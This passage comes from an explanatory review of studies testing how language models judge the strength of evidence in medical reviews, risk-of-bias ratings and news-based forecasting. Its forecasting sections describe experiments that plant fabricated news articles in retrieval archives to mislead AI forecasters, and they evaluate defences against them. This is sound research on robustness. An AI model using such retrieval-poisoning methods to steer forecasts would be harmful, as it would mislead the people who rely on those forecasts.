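Low-certainty questions may also be harder for other reasons. Their studies are more likely to be small or to conflict, so the answer depends more on pooling the numbers correctly. A second team of experts might also disagree with the first, but nobody measured how well such a team would do on MedEvidence.

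The answer format also gives a model little room to express doubt about weak evidence. The right answer is "lower" whether the reviewers wrote that a drug "may reduce" a risk or that it "reduces" it. A model that treats weak and strong evidence alike gets both questions right, while a cautious model that answers "uncertain effect" when the reviewers wrote "may reduce" loses a point.

DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when all the sources agreed with the reviewers' conclusion and on 41% when none did. This is another argument for the claim, but the agreement labels came from DeepSeek V3's own answers. The model answered each question from one source at a time, and a source counted as agreeing if that answer was right. For a question with only one source, this nearly repeats the original test, so the model should score close to 100% when the source "agrees" and close to 0% when it doesn't,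 however sceptical it is.

The 41% may even count in the model's favour. It means that, on questions with several sources, the model sometimes found an answer it had not found from any one source alone. It may have combined the sources, as reviewers do when several small trials are each inconclusive but together show an effect.

Polzak and colleagues also prompted the models to summarise each article, note its design and population, and assign a level of evidence. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. This is weak evidence about whether GRADE would help, because the prompt didn't use it. The prompt's levels depended mostly on study design, much like those in the evidence pyramid. Cochrane reviews of treatments rely mainly on randomised trials, so most articles would have received similar levels. The models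 also wrote their final answers from the summaries, which may have left out important details.

Individual answers are better evidence of credulity. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the group that took the drug but not in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 wrongly inferred from this that the drug works. The two groups may have improved by similar amounts even though only one improvement reached statistical significance. The Cochrane reviewers compared the groups directly and found no difference. All 24 models got this question wrong.

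But DeepSeek V3 could also be too cautious. Three trials tested whether a device that closes a hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drug treatment, and none found a significant benefit in its main analysis. Sixteen models correctly answered "no difference", but DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because a secondary analysis in one trial found a benefit. On another question, however, DeepSeek V3 was the only model to notice that a study of 87 infants with two cases of a bowel disease was too small to support a conclusion.

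The models often lacked the information needed to detect the flaws that worried the reviewers. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 articles, and an abstract seldom explains how a trial concealed treatment assignments or handled missing data. The strongest models usually did better with full text.

The models seldom answered that the evidence was too weak to decide, and they sometimes repeated a trial's conclusion without checking it. These results do not support the broader claim that the models have no scepticism.

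### Naming the strength of the evidence

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked models to rate the evidence directly. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn each of 8,533 Cochrane review abstracts into a question and an answer, and to label the quality of the evidence as high, moderate, low, very low or missing. They then gave two other OpenAI models only the question.

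| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Say whether trials and observational studies disagreed | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| Name the quality of the evidence | 32.1% | 38.8% |

An accuracy of 38.8% isn't impressive, since random guessing among five labels would be right 20% of the time and always choosing the most common label would do better. But the models were given no studies to weigh, so they had to remember or guess how good the evidence on a topic was. Memory clearly helped them answer the questions themselves. GPT-5 answered 59% of questions correctly when the review had fewer than ten citations and 79% when it was among the most cited.

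The labels are also imperfect. When Wang and Chen checked 100 of the Cochrane items by hand, 86% fully matched the source and another 6% were partly correct. A model could therefore lose points for disagreeing with an incorrect GPT-4o label.

GPT-5 had the same weakness as the models in MedEvidence. It recognised 76% of the cases where the answer was "yes" but only 37% of those where the answer was "no evidence".

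Wang and Chen also had GPT-4o-mini use a 1-to-5 scale to score the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations. They judged its scores against the association's own grades rather than GPT-4o's.

| Official level | Type of evidence | Average score from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several randomised trials, or a pooled analysis of trials | 4.1 to 4.2 |
| B | A single randomised trial, or non-randomised studies | About 3.9 |
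| C | Limited data or expert opinion | 3.6 to 3.8 |

The scores are in the right order but very close together. Evidence from several trials scores about half a point higher than expert opinion. GPT-4o-mini also failed to clearly separate randomised from non-randomised evidence within level B, which is the first distinction GRADE makes. Samet's army captains had a similar problem with the Admiralty Code. They could rank its ratings but didn't agree on how much to believe each one.

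A model's internal activity may contain more information about the strength of evidence than its answers do. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this with 22 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models were given short medical claims without any supporting evidence and asked to grade the strength of the evidence for each. Their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical program that predicted each claim's actual grade from the models' internal activity scored about 72 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

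This result resembles the gap between naming the better source and using it, but it is weaker than it looks because most of the signal came from the wording of the claims and didn't carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. The grades are also questionable. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which the study graded by ranking them against each other on an automatic risk-of-bias score. One sentence about a trial doesn't show how it ranks among nearly 20,000 others, so it isn't surprising that the model's stated grades were no better than chance.

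### Rating single trials for bias

Several teams have asked models to judge risk of bias with Cochrane's tools, either RoB 2 or its predecessor, RoB 1. These tests come closer to weighing evidence because the model reads the trial report and looks for flaws.

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen et al., 2026), a preregistered study, tested four models on 100 trials for each tool, RoB 1 and RoB 2, and compared their ratings with those in published reviews. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum et al., 2025) tested an early Anthropic model on RoB 2. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde et al., 2025) was meant to cover both tools, but all the reviews sampled had used RoB 1.

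| Study | Model | When tested | Tool | Kappa for the overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | February 2024 | RoB 2 | 0.22 |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | February 2025 | RoB 1 | 0.22 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | Spring 2025 | RoB 2 | 0.06 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Grok 3 | Spring 2025 | RoB 2 | 0.09 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Spring 2025 | RoB 2 | 0.12 |
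| Nyrhi and colleagues | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Spring 2025 | RoB 2 | 0.13 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | The same four models | Spring 2025 | RoB 1 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

These kappas are low, but in the 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues, trained people reached only 0.16 on RoB 2, and 0.42 after they had practised and written a guide for one specific review. The models therefore scored in roughly the same range as people without that preparation. The comparison is approximate, partly because Claude 2's kappa gives partial credit for near misses and those from Nyrhi and colleagues don't.

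The models were also inconsistent. When a second researcher repeated the RoB 2 ratings in a new session, kappa between a model's two sets of ratings was only 0.34 to 0.52, which limits how closely its ratings can agree with any other rater's.

Agreement by domain is more informative than the overall figures. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 40 trials with RoB 2. Three trained reviewers rated the same trials and settled their differences, so the study also measures how often two groups of people agree. The ratings concerned the effect of being assigned to a treatment in half the trials and the effect of following it in the other half.

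| Domain | Claude and Cochrane agree | Claude and the reviewers agree | The reviewers and Cochrane agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Departures from treatment (assigned) | 57.5% | 65% | 85% |
| Departures from treatment (followed) | 50% | 55% | 95% |
| Missing data | 70% | 83.8% | 85% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Selection of the reported result | 73.8% | 93.8% | 77.5% |
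| Overall (assigned) | 57.5% | 65% | 85% |
| Overall (followed) | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Claude's ratings matched Cochrane's about as often as the reviewers' did on randomisation, measurement and selective reporting. Claude did much worse on departures from the intended treatment, where a rater has to judge whether something that went wrong in the trial could have changed the result. The comparison with the reviewers may slightly overstate Claude's performance, because Huang and colleagues refined their prompt on six other trials until the ratings it produced matched the reviewers' closely enough.

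Claude answered 83% of the tool's factual signalling questions correctly on average, but it was worse at drawing conclusions from them. When the researchers replaced its ratings for departures from treatment with ratings that the official RoB 2 algorithm derived from its answers, agreement with the reviewers rose from 55% to 95% in the trials about following a treatment. This increase is not strong evidence for using the algorithm, because the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials "high risk", so a rater that always said "high risk" would also have scored 95%. In the trials about assignment, where the ratings varied more, the algorithm raised agreement only from 65% to 67.5%.

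Some errors were simple failures to draw an inference. In one report, Claude found a sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with a random-number function in Excel, but then answered that there was no information on whether the sequence was random.

Other studies found the same contrast between stated facts and judgments. ChatGPT-4o agreed with Cochrane on 79% of trials for randomisation but only 51% for the overall judgment. Claude 2's agreement with Cochrane ranged from 71% for outcome measurement to 41% for the overall judgment. Its kappa was highest for missing data (0.31) and lowest for selective reporting (0.10), partly because it missed that a trial had no published plan or didn't use the plan it had.

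Memorization could explain some of the agreement, since Cochrane's ratings are public and may have been in the models' training data. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to prevent Claude 2 from recalling the ratings by giving it the RoB 2 instructions without the tool's name.

### Too lenient or too strict?

In several studies, the models were too lenient, which gives flawed studies more weight than they deserve. Being too strict would instead discard good evidence. In 18 cases, Claude 2 and Cochrane gave opposite ratings for risk of bias, one "low" and the other "high", and Claude 2 gave the "low" rating in 16 of them. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues checked the original reports and agreed with Cochrane in six cases and with Claude 2 in none. They rated the other 12 "some concerns".

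ChatGPT-4o showed a similar pattern. Cochrane reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials "high risk", and ChatGPT rated 12 of these "low" and 13 "unclear". It was more lenient than the reviewers in 30 of their 37 disagreements. However, it saw only the methods section of each report, and some flaws, such as many dropouts, might appear only in the results. *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers* (Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues, 2025) also found that a customised ChatGPT gave slightly more "low risk" ratings than people did.

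Models have also scored whole guidelines higher than people have. Researchers use a checklist called AGREE II to judge how carefully a guideline was made, which covers things like who took part in writing it. Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, found two studies that compared GPT-4o's scores with people's. In one, on 28 guidelines about monitoring drug levels, GPT-4o scored 12.5% higher on average, although its scores for individual guidelines could be well above or below the human ones. In the other, on 54 documents about day surgery, it scored between 22 and 60 percentage points higher, depending on the part of the checklist.

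A common cause may be how models deal with missing information. When Cochrane's reviewers complained that a report didn't say whether staff could foresee the next assignment, Claude 2 tended to assume they couldn't. GPT-4o gave guidelines credit for consulting the right people when the details were missing. People sometimes make such assumptions too. In one review, Cochrane's reviewers assumed that a trial had concealed its assignments properly because an experienced investigator had run it. That inference may be reasonable, but Huang and colleagues' reviewers, who followed stricter criteria, rated such trials more harshly.

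By contrast, Nyrhi and colleagues found that the four models they tested tended to rate trials more harshly on RoB 2 than human reviewers had. Only 38% of the trials that ChatGPT o3 rated "high risk" had that rating in the published reviews. The models often failed to find a trial's protocol, even when it was public, and marked the trial down for it. But when the researchers used the human rating for selective reporting wherever the protocol was missing, ChatGPT o3's overall agreement didn't improve, so missing protocols can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

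The direction of the error therefore depends on the model, the material it is given and the instructions. Even in the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, Gemini Flash 2.0 gave a "high risk" rating to only 5% of the trials that people had rated that way. A user who wants to correct for leniency would first have to measure it for the particular model and task.

Rose and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one of the two people who normally rate each trial, with another person settling disagreements. They estimate that this would cut human effort by about a third, even compared with pairs of reviewers who agree 81% of the time. The estimate does not account for mistakes. If a person and a lenient model both overlook a flaw, there is no disagreement to settle, so nobody checks the rating again.

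### Newer models and full GRADE ratings

Most of these results come from models that are now well out of date, and even a recent paper may have tested old models. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) carried out the RoB 2 study in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* between December 2024 and February 2025 but published it in September 2026. There seem to be no published RoB 2 tests of the strongest models of late 2026.

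The few results for somewhat newer models are mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covers research on microbes and cancer, GPT-5's appraisals of the papers were closest to the experts', while Gemini models were more lenient. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether GPT-5.5 and four small open models give too much credit to multiple reports of the same trial, a medical version of the copied news story. Its title refers to the difference between recognising a shared origin and allowing for it.

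A full GRADE rating is harder to automate than a risk-of-bias rating because it also requires judgments about inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Altammami and colleagues describe two specialised programs for parts of this work. One matched human judgments 97% of the time on imprecision, 90% on inconsistency and 73% on risk of bias. The other did fairly well on risk of bias but poorly on inconsistency. Researchers tested the programs on different data with different measures, so their results don't show which judgment is harder. No published test appears to have had a general-purpose language model work through all five reasons for lowering a rating while independent experts checked each step.

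The benchmark closest to this topic is *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which tests research agents on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight models searched the medical literature, answered each question, and rated the certainty of the evidence using GRADE, with reasons. Another language model scored the answers against the reviews. The study included no commercial models, and physicians have not yet finished checking the scoring criteria.

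When the agents could find the Cochrane review itself, they scored between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. Their most common fault was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence, such as "reduces" where the review's rating supported only "may reduce". This happened in 19% to 33% of the answers, and in 78% of those the wording was too strong. The separate criterion for the stated GRADE level is easy to meet because it allows answers one level too high or too low. An agent that always answered "moderate" would meet it on 55 of the 65 questions.

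An agent that finds the Cochrane review can copy its rating. To prevent that, Gumus hid the reviews for 40 of the questions and limited the search to studies that existed when the reviewers searched. The agents' scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Those scores also reflect how well the agents searched and how many steps they had, so poor weighing of evidence may account for only part of the drop.

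## What weak source weighing does to forecasts

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human ones. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between bots and human professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The weaker bots are still far behind, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

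Another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, ranks people and bots on one leaderboard. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places in late August. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had finished first and second.

The results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically level with them. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes parity. The company, which provides superforecasters' predictions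 to clients, says that language models haven't matched them in a small sample of its client work. It also argues that an AI that anchors its forecasts to market prices will shift them whenever the market overreacts to prominent news.

### Good scores with poor weighing

A forecaster can do well on these tests without weighing sources well. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had received. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably beat it, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. A program that repeated the price without reading any news would have outscored most of them.

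Bad weighing also barely changes a forecaster's average score if it affects only a few questions. In the dockworkers example, counting a copied story as independent added 0.09 to the Brier score. If that happens on one question in twenty, the average gets worse by only 0.0045. Researchers can detect such mistakes by changing one piece of evidence and measuring how far the forecast moves.

### Adding a fabricated article

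Lu and Zhang did this with 500 ForecastBench questions that had already resolved and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. The forecasters could use only articles that a crawler had collected before the forecast date. Two forecasters used Qwen2.5-7B and one used Hermes-3-8B, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The second Qwen forecaster had instructions to rely on base rates and to treat single-source reports sceptically.

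The researchers had a language model write news articles that supported one answer to each question, then added them to the archive. When the basic Qwen forecaster had initially given the supported answer less than a 50% chance, adding one article raised that chance above 50% in 56% of cases, and adding five did so in 74%. On whether Nice would win the French football league, five articles raised the forecast from 25% to 85%, while the market price was 1%.

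Some forecasts would have moved anyway. These systems give slightly different answers each time, and merely repeating a run moved 12% of forecasts across 50%. Extra coverage of a topic can also shift a forecast, whatever the coverage contains. As a control, Lu and Zhang added five neutral articles that gave equal weight to both answers, then subtracted their effect. For articles supporting "yes", the calculation is:

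net shift = shift with fabricated articles − shift with neutral articles = 0.215 − 0.036 = 0.179

Five fabricated articles moved 74% of eligible forecasts from "no" to "yes", but five neutral articles moved 30%, so the net effect of the fabricated ones was 44 percentage points. Lu and Zhang ran this control only with five articles. The 56% figure for a single article therefore includes some movement unrelated to what the article claimed.

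The publisher's name made almost no difference. The shift was 0.215 when the articles carried the names of major wire services and 0.212 when they carried those of obscure websites. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where a story comes from. But the cause may be the system's design more than the model. Like those in the system by Halawi and colleagues, its instructions for summarising articles don't require the summary to include where the information comes from, so the publisher's name may never have reached the forecasting step. In the tests with real outlets, models that could see the names often responded strongly to them.

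### Why a stricter filter made things worse

The second Qwen forecaster, which used a stricter relevance filter, was more accurate on ordinary news than the basic version but easier to mislead, with a net shift of 0.221 instead of 0.179. It kept at most five articles, each rated at least 5 out of 6 for relevance, while the basic version kept up to ten rated at least 4.

The fabricated articles received an average rating of 5.8 and the genuine ones 3.4, so raising the threshold removed mostly genuine articles. Fabricated articles made up 4.1 of the 10 the basic version kept and 3.7 of the 5 the stricter version kept, so their share rose from 41% to 74%. The two versions also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter. But the stricter version was told to be more sceptical, which should have made it harder to mislead.

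### What the defences achieved

Lu and Zhang tried restricting the system to the 2,000 publishers that appear most often in the archive. This removed the entire effect of fabricated articles from unknown sites, and the Brier score on ordinary news stayed about the same. However, the list is useful only if the system can verify who published an article, and the archive's publisher field is just a label. Frequency also doesn't measure accuracy, and the list would exclude a small local paper even if it had the best reporting on a port dispute.

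Another defence is to make a separate forecast from each article, plus one from no articles, and report the median. Suppose a system makes seven forecasts this way and one rests on a fabricated article. The median is the fourth-highest number, so it hardly depends on whether the misled forecast is 60% or 99%. In the experiment, this method reduced the average shift caused by one fabricated article from 0.13 to 0.03. It also improved the Brier score on ordinary news from 0.250 to 0.222. The method stops working once fabricated articles outnumber genuine ones, and with five fabricated articles the shift was still 0.132.

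The method also counts every article equally, so five reprints of one wire story count five times. Using the median limits the effect of one bad article, but it doesn't prevent copies from being counted as independent evidence.

### Weak forecasters

The forecasters in this study were poor even before the researchers added anything. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes". A program that always answered 15% would have a Brier score of 0.127, better than every forecaster tested. The table shows the Brier scores:

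| Forecaster | No news | Ordinary news | Five fabricated "yes" articles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, basic | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.451 |
| Qwen, stricter filter and sceptical prompt | Not reported | 0.184 | 0.432 |
| Hermes | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.367 |
| Always 15% | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Market price | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

Even genuine news worsened the basic Qwen forecaster's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. Nearly all of the increase came from forecasts that were too high on average. The Brier score includes the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, which was 15%. Without news, the average forecast was 33%, so the gap added (0.33 − 0.15)², or about 0.03, to the score. With news, the average forecast was 49% and the gap added about 0.12. The model seems to have treated coverage of a possibility as a sign that it would happen.

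A model that reacts so strongly to genuine news will probably react strongly to fabricated news too. The results therefore can't show how a better forecaster would behave.

### Stronger models followed the article too

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar experiment with five newer models: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.3 Flash. These are far stronger than the small models, though not the best available at the end of 2026. The researchers used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets, and placed a fabricated article about an invented event among the passages the model read. Among forecasts that had contradicted the article, 82% of those on share-price questions and 74% of those on prediction-market questions changed to agree with it.

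Here too, some forecasts changed by chance. About 17% of opposing share forecasts switched when the researchers repeated the run. As a further control, they replaced the fabricated article with a genuine one that the system hadn't retrieved. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on shares, compared with 64% for the fabricated one. For the market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. Adding a document therefore explains only about a third of the effect. But the genuine articles weren't written to favour one answer, so they were naturally less decisive.

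A high switching rate alone doesn't prove that a forecaster weighs sources badly. Suppose a forecaster starts at 40% and reads a specific report from a source that is right 80% of the time. The odds rise from 2/3 to 8/3, a probability of 73%, so a careful reader would switch too. Zhang and Stadie attributed their articles to invented wire services, and their design doesn't establish how much trust an unfamiliar service deserves.

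A test with contradictory articles gives clearer evidence. Two such articles should cancel out if they are equally reliable. With no fabricated article, 68% of the share forecasts predicted a move too small to act on. That fell to 30% with one fabricated article, and adding a second that argued the opposite raised it only to 31%. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction.

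One of the two articles may have been more convincing, which would justify some movement in the forecasts, but they should still have been less decisive than when there was no contradiction.

### Wider searches find more of everything

In those tests, the researchers made sure the model read the article. To test whether systems would find it themselves, they rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from published descriptions: the AIA Forecaster, whose technical report Stadie co-wrote, and xAI's Grok system. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search and forecast separately, then a supervisor reviews their work. The Grok system averages eight forecasts.

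Each cell gives the share of runs in which the search found the fabricated article, followed by the share of opposing forecasts that switched:

| Questions | Single search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economics | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

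The multi-agent systems run many different searches, so they are less likely to miss useful evidence but more likely to pick up bad evidence. The difference in switching rates is clearest in politics, where the multi-agent systems switched at least twice as often as the single-search system. The rates for shares are hard to compare, because about 20% of the single-search system's opposing forecasts switched even when it hadn't found the article.

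These systems dilute a bad article by reading it alongside many others. With the GPT, Gemini and GLM models, the AIA Forecaster switched 54% of its opposing share forecasts when the article was guaranteed to be included, compared with 80% for a single search. With Grok 4.20, it switched 96%, so dilution depends on the model giving the other articles some weight.

The search results may overstate the danger on the open web. The archives held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, so an article was much easier to find than it would be among millions of pages. The rebuilt systems also lacked the companies' own search and ranking.

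### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models single passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones, because they could not check events that happened after their training ended. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 0.98/0.46, or about 2.1. If one article in a hundred is fabricated, a flag raises the probability that a particular article is fabricated from 1% to only about 2%.

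The models did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, and identified it 94% of the time. Apparently they can rank passages by how suspicious they look but can't determine how much suspicion is warranted. Samet's army captains had much the same problem with the Admiralty Code.

While forecasting, the models questioned the invented event in only 4% to 6% of their explanations, although 77% to 95% of their forecasts relied on it.

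The AIA Forecaster's supervisor was better at spotting weak sourcing. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, it flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. Like the models that could name the better source but didn't follow it, the system recorded a good reason for doubt and didn't use it. The high-confidence rule is at least part of the cause here, and the developers could change it.

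Reading a forecaster's explanation may help a user spot a bad source. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, on 489 questions with one misleading article each. The model followed the article and cited it on 81% of the questions, discussed it but did not follow it on 15%, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

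The explanations were less informative about genuine sources. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one real article at a time, the probability changed by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those, the reasoning changed no more than it would have if the model had answered again, so a user reading it could not have told that the missing article mattered.

Sarfati and colleagues say the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. But their experiment used only one kind of misleading article. To support that claim, a study would need to give the model the same report with stronger and weaker sourcing and compare how much its forecasts shift.

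### An unchanged average

In Zhang and Stadie's test on shares, following the fabricated articles didn't make the forecasters less accurate on average. The researchers had chosen each article's direction before the outcome was known, and it turned out to be right about half the time. The table shows how often the forecasters predicted the right direction:

| Questions | Without the article | With the article |
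|---|---|---|
| Article's direction proved wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Article's direction proved right | 46% | 86% |
| All | 48% | 52% |

A user who looked only at the average would see no problem, even though the forecasts now mostly repeated the article's guess. The rise from 48% to 52% could be due to chance.

In Lu and Zhang's results, five fabricated articles supporting "no" improved the basic Qwen forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217. Most questions resolved "no" and its forecasts had been too high, so the fabricated articles happened to move them in the right direction. A benchmark that used only the Brier score would have counted the forecaster's reliance on fabricated news as an improvement.

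### Caution has a price

In Zhang and Stadie's basic test, removing every passage that a model flagged as fabricated cut the switching rate for shares from 74% to 23%. But the filter was too aggressive, and also removed 34% of genuine passages and 47% of fresh genuine articles. With no fabricated article present, it changed 27% of decisions, while simply repeating the run changed 18%.

Splitting the archive into eight parts, making a forecast from each, and taking the median cut the rate from 82% to 14% when only one part contained the article. It also reduced the response to genuine fresh articles by about a third. Combining both defences worked against small numbers of fabricated articles but not against larger and subtler sets. The combination requires 48 model calls per forecast and works only for someone who controls the archive, so a system that searches the open web can't use it.

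Neither defence weighs sources by their quality. The filter makes a yes-or-no decision from the text alone, and the median counts each part of the archive equally. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events that only one source reports, but haven't tested it.

How a source's track record affects a strong model's forecasts is also largely untested. GPT-6 Sol reliably followed track records in the invented scenarios, but there seems to be no published test of whether it or a comparable model does so when it has to find those records and give a probability that will be scored.

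### Real news can mislead too

Most news that misleads a forecaster is probably not fabricated. It may be accurate but weak evidence for the question. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions about events from the first half of 2025, first without news and then with up to ten snippets published before each question. There were 25 questions in each of six subjects, so a single answer changes a subject's accuracy by 4 points. The table shows accuracy without and then with news for two of the subjects and for all six together:

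| Model | Entertainment | Finance | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% → 56% | 56% → 60% | 63% → 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% → 56% | 44% → 56% | 63% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% → 40% | 48% → 52% | 63% → 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 44% | 40% → 68% | 66% → 63% |

The overall changes are too small to show that news helped GPT-5 or hurt the others. In entertainment, however, three of the four models lost at least 12 points.

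The study's Brier scores don't help, because some of them appear to be wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions without news but scored 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34 (0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.25), which assumes the model was completely certain whenever it was wrong and barely above 50% whenever it was right. The researchers may have treated a confident "no" as a high probability of "yes".

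Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning to find errors. One question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered "no" with 85% confidence. After it read headlines suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it answered "yes" with 65% confidence. The headlines might have accurately reported what people expected, but the question required the tariffs to be in force by a deadline. The headlines would count as indirect evidence under GRADE, and rating the outlet wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

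In another case, a model gave recent headlines more weight than the longer history. It had correctly predicted that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on June 13, but changed its answer after reading about record highs and analysts' higher targets. That news was true but already public, so share prices probably reflected it.

These examples show that such errors happen but not how often, because Karkar and Chopra don't count them. They also describe an error that has little to do with weighing. The question was about applications to an academic programme called MATS, but the search returned articles about a truck show with the same initials.

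### Scoring the sources a forecaster chose

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, try to score a forecaster's sources separately from its answer. Their benchmark has 345 resolved questions and 14,141 articles. An agent receives a simulated date, can search only for articles published before it, and submits a forecast with its sources. After a question has resolved, another AI system searches for articles that help explain the outcome. These form the hindsight set. The score is:

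source precision = cited sources that are in the hindsight set / all cited sources

If an agent cites eight articles about the dockworkers' dispute and five are in the hindsight set, its source precision is 5/8, or 62.5%.

Chi and colleagues tested six models on up to 120 questions each, leaving out those a model might have known about from its training:

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Source precision |
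|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 74.1% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.9% | 73.5% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7% | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.4% | 67.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 67.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.4% | 59.3% | 59.7% |

Search improved every model's accuracy, by 10 points on average, so retrieved news doesn't generally make forecasts worse. These agents chose their own searches, while Karkar and Chopra's models received whatever a search for the question returned.

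Correct forecasts had only slightly better sources than incorrect ones, with average source precision of 63.7% against 61.5%. The gap was much wider, at 62.6% against 48.0%, when agents also had to draw a graph of the events and causes behind their forecast. This could mean that careful reasoning makes good sources more useful, or that easier questions have both better sources and more correct answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, by contrast, tended to cite more relevant sources when it was wrong. Requiring the graph also lowered average accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%, so it isn't an obvious remedy.

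Source precision measures whether an article turned out to matter, not whether it was reliable. An accurate report that talks had broken down might be missing from the hindsight set because the two sides later reached a deal. An agent that cited it would lose credit, even though the report was good evidence at the time. The measure also requires the exact article, so an agent gets no credit for citing another outlet's equally good report of the same event. If several reprints of one story are in the set, each counts as a separate good source.

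The AI system that built the reference material also made mistakes. Human annotators checked 492 of the events it had identified and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the claim.

Finally, the formula doesn't measure how much each source influenced the forecast. An agent that cites five good articles and one rumour has a source precision of 83%, even if it based its probability entirely on the rumour. The removal test by Sarfati and colleagues could show how far the forecast moves without each article, but someone would still have to work out how far it should have moved.

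## What research agents cite in long reports

A forecast is a single number, but a research agent's report often has dozens of citations that a reader can follow. Researchers can therefore audit what agents cite on the open web without planting any evidence.

Suppose a report on the port dispute says that 92% of the dockworkers voted to strike, and links to a web page. There are four things to check:

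- Does the page exist?
- Does it support the sentence? It might cover the vote but give a different figure.
- Is it a good source? The official count is better than a forum post that mentions it.
- Was better evidence available? The agent may have cited the forum post although the official count was online.

Most citation audits check only whether the cited page exists or whether it supports the sentence, but a citation can pass both tests and still be poor evidence.

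### Links that lead nowhere

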